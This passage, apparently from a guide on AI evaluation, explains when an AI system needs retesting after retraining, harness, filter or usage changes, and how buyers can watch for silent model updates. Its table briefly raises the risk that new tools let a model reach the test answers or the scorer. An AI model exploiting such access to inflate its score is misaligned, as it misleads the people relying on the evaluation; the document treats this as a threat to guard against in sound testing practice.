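The verdict applies to the system the testers examined. Bertolino and Strigini say that when software must be extremely reliable, the normal rule is to restart testing from scratch after any repair. Repairs improve programs on average, but nobody can be sure that a particular repair did. Littlewood and Strigini add that a bad repair could make a program worse by any amount, and that only a long run without failures can restore confidence.

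AI developers change their systems too often to retest them completely each time. They can limit the work by identifying which evidence each change affects.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The developer retrains the model or replaces it with a new version | Everything, including contamination, because the training data may now contain the old test |
| The developer changes the instructions, tools, memory or computing budget | The success rate, and whether new tools let the model reach the answers or the scorer |
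| The developer changes only a filter that blocks harmful answers | The safeguards and the rate of wrongly blocked requests; tests of the model without the filter still stand |
| A customer uses the system for different work or in another language | The success rate, on a new random sample from that use, and a search for new weaknesses |
| Test problems leak, or somebody publishes a better attack or elicitation method | The part of the claim that relied on the leaked problems or the older method |
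| Someone finds a fault in the scorer | Possibly nothing, if the evaluator kept the answers and can score them again |

Harness changes deserve more attention than they usually get, because Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% on a harness that let it keep more information. No retest is needed after a change, such as a new price, that doesn't affect what the model receives, what it can do or who uses it.

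For a small change, such as one reworded instruction, the parties might agree on a shorter check. The testers rerun every case that failed earlier, along with a new random sample, and do a full retest if either result is worse than before by more than chance would explain. The new sample is needed because a developer who has seen the earlier failures may have fixed only those cases.

Suppliers sometimes update AI models without telling customers, so a buyer who relies on a tested claim should ask for a fixed version and for notice before it changes. If the supplier won't agree, the buyer can keep a private set of test cases and run some of them every week. A sudden change in the results would mean that the verdict may no longer apply, but steady results on a few dozen cases would not prove that the model is the same.
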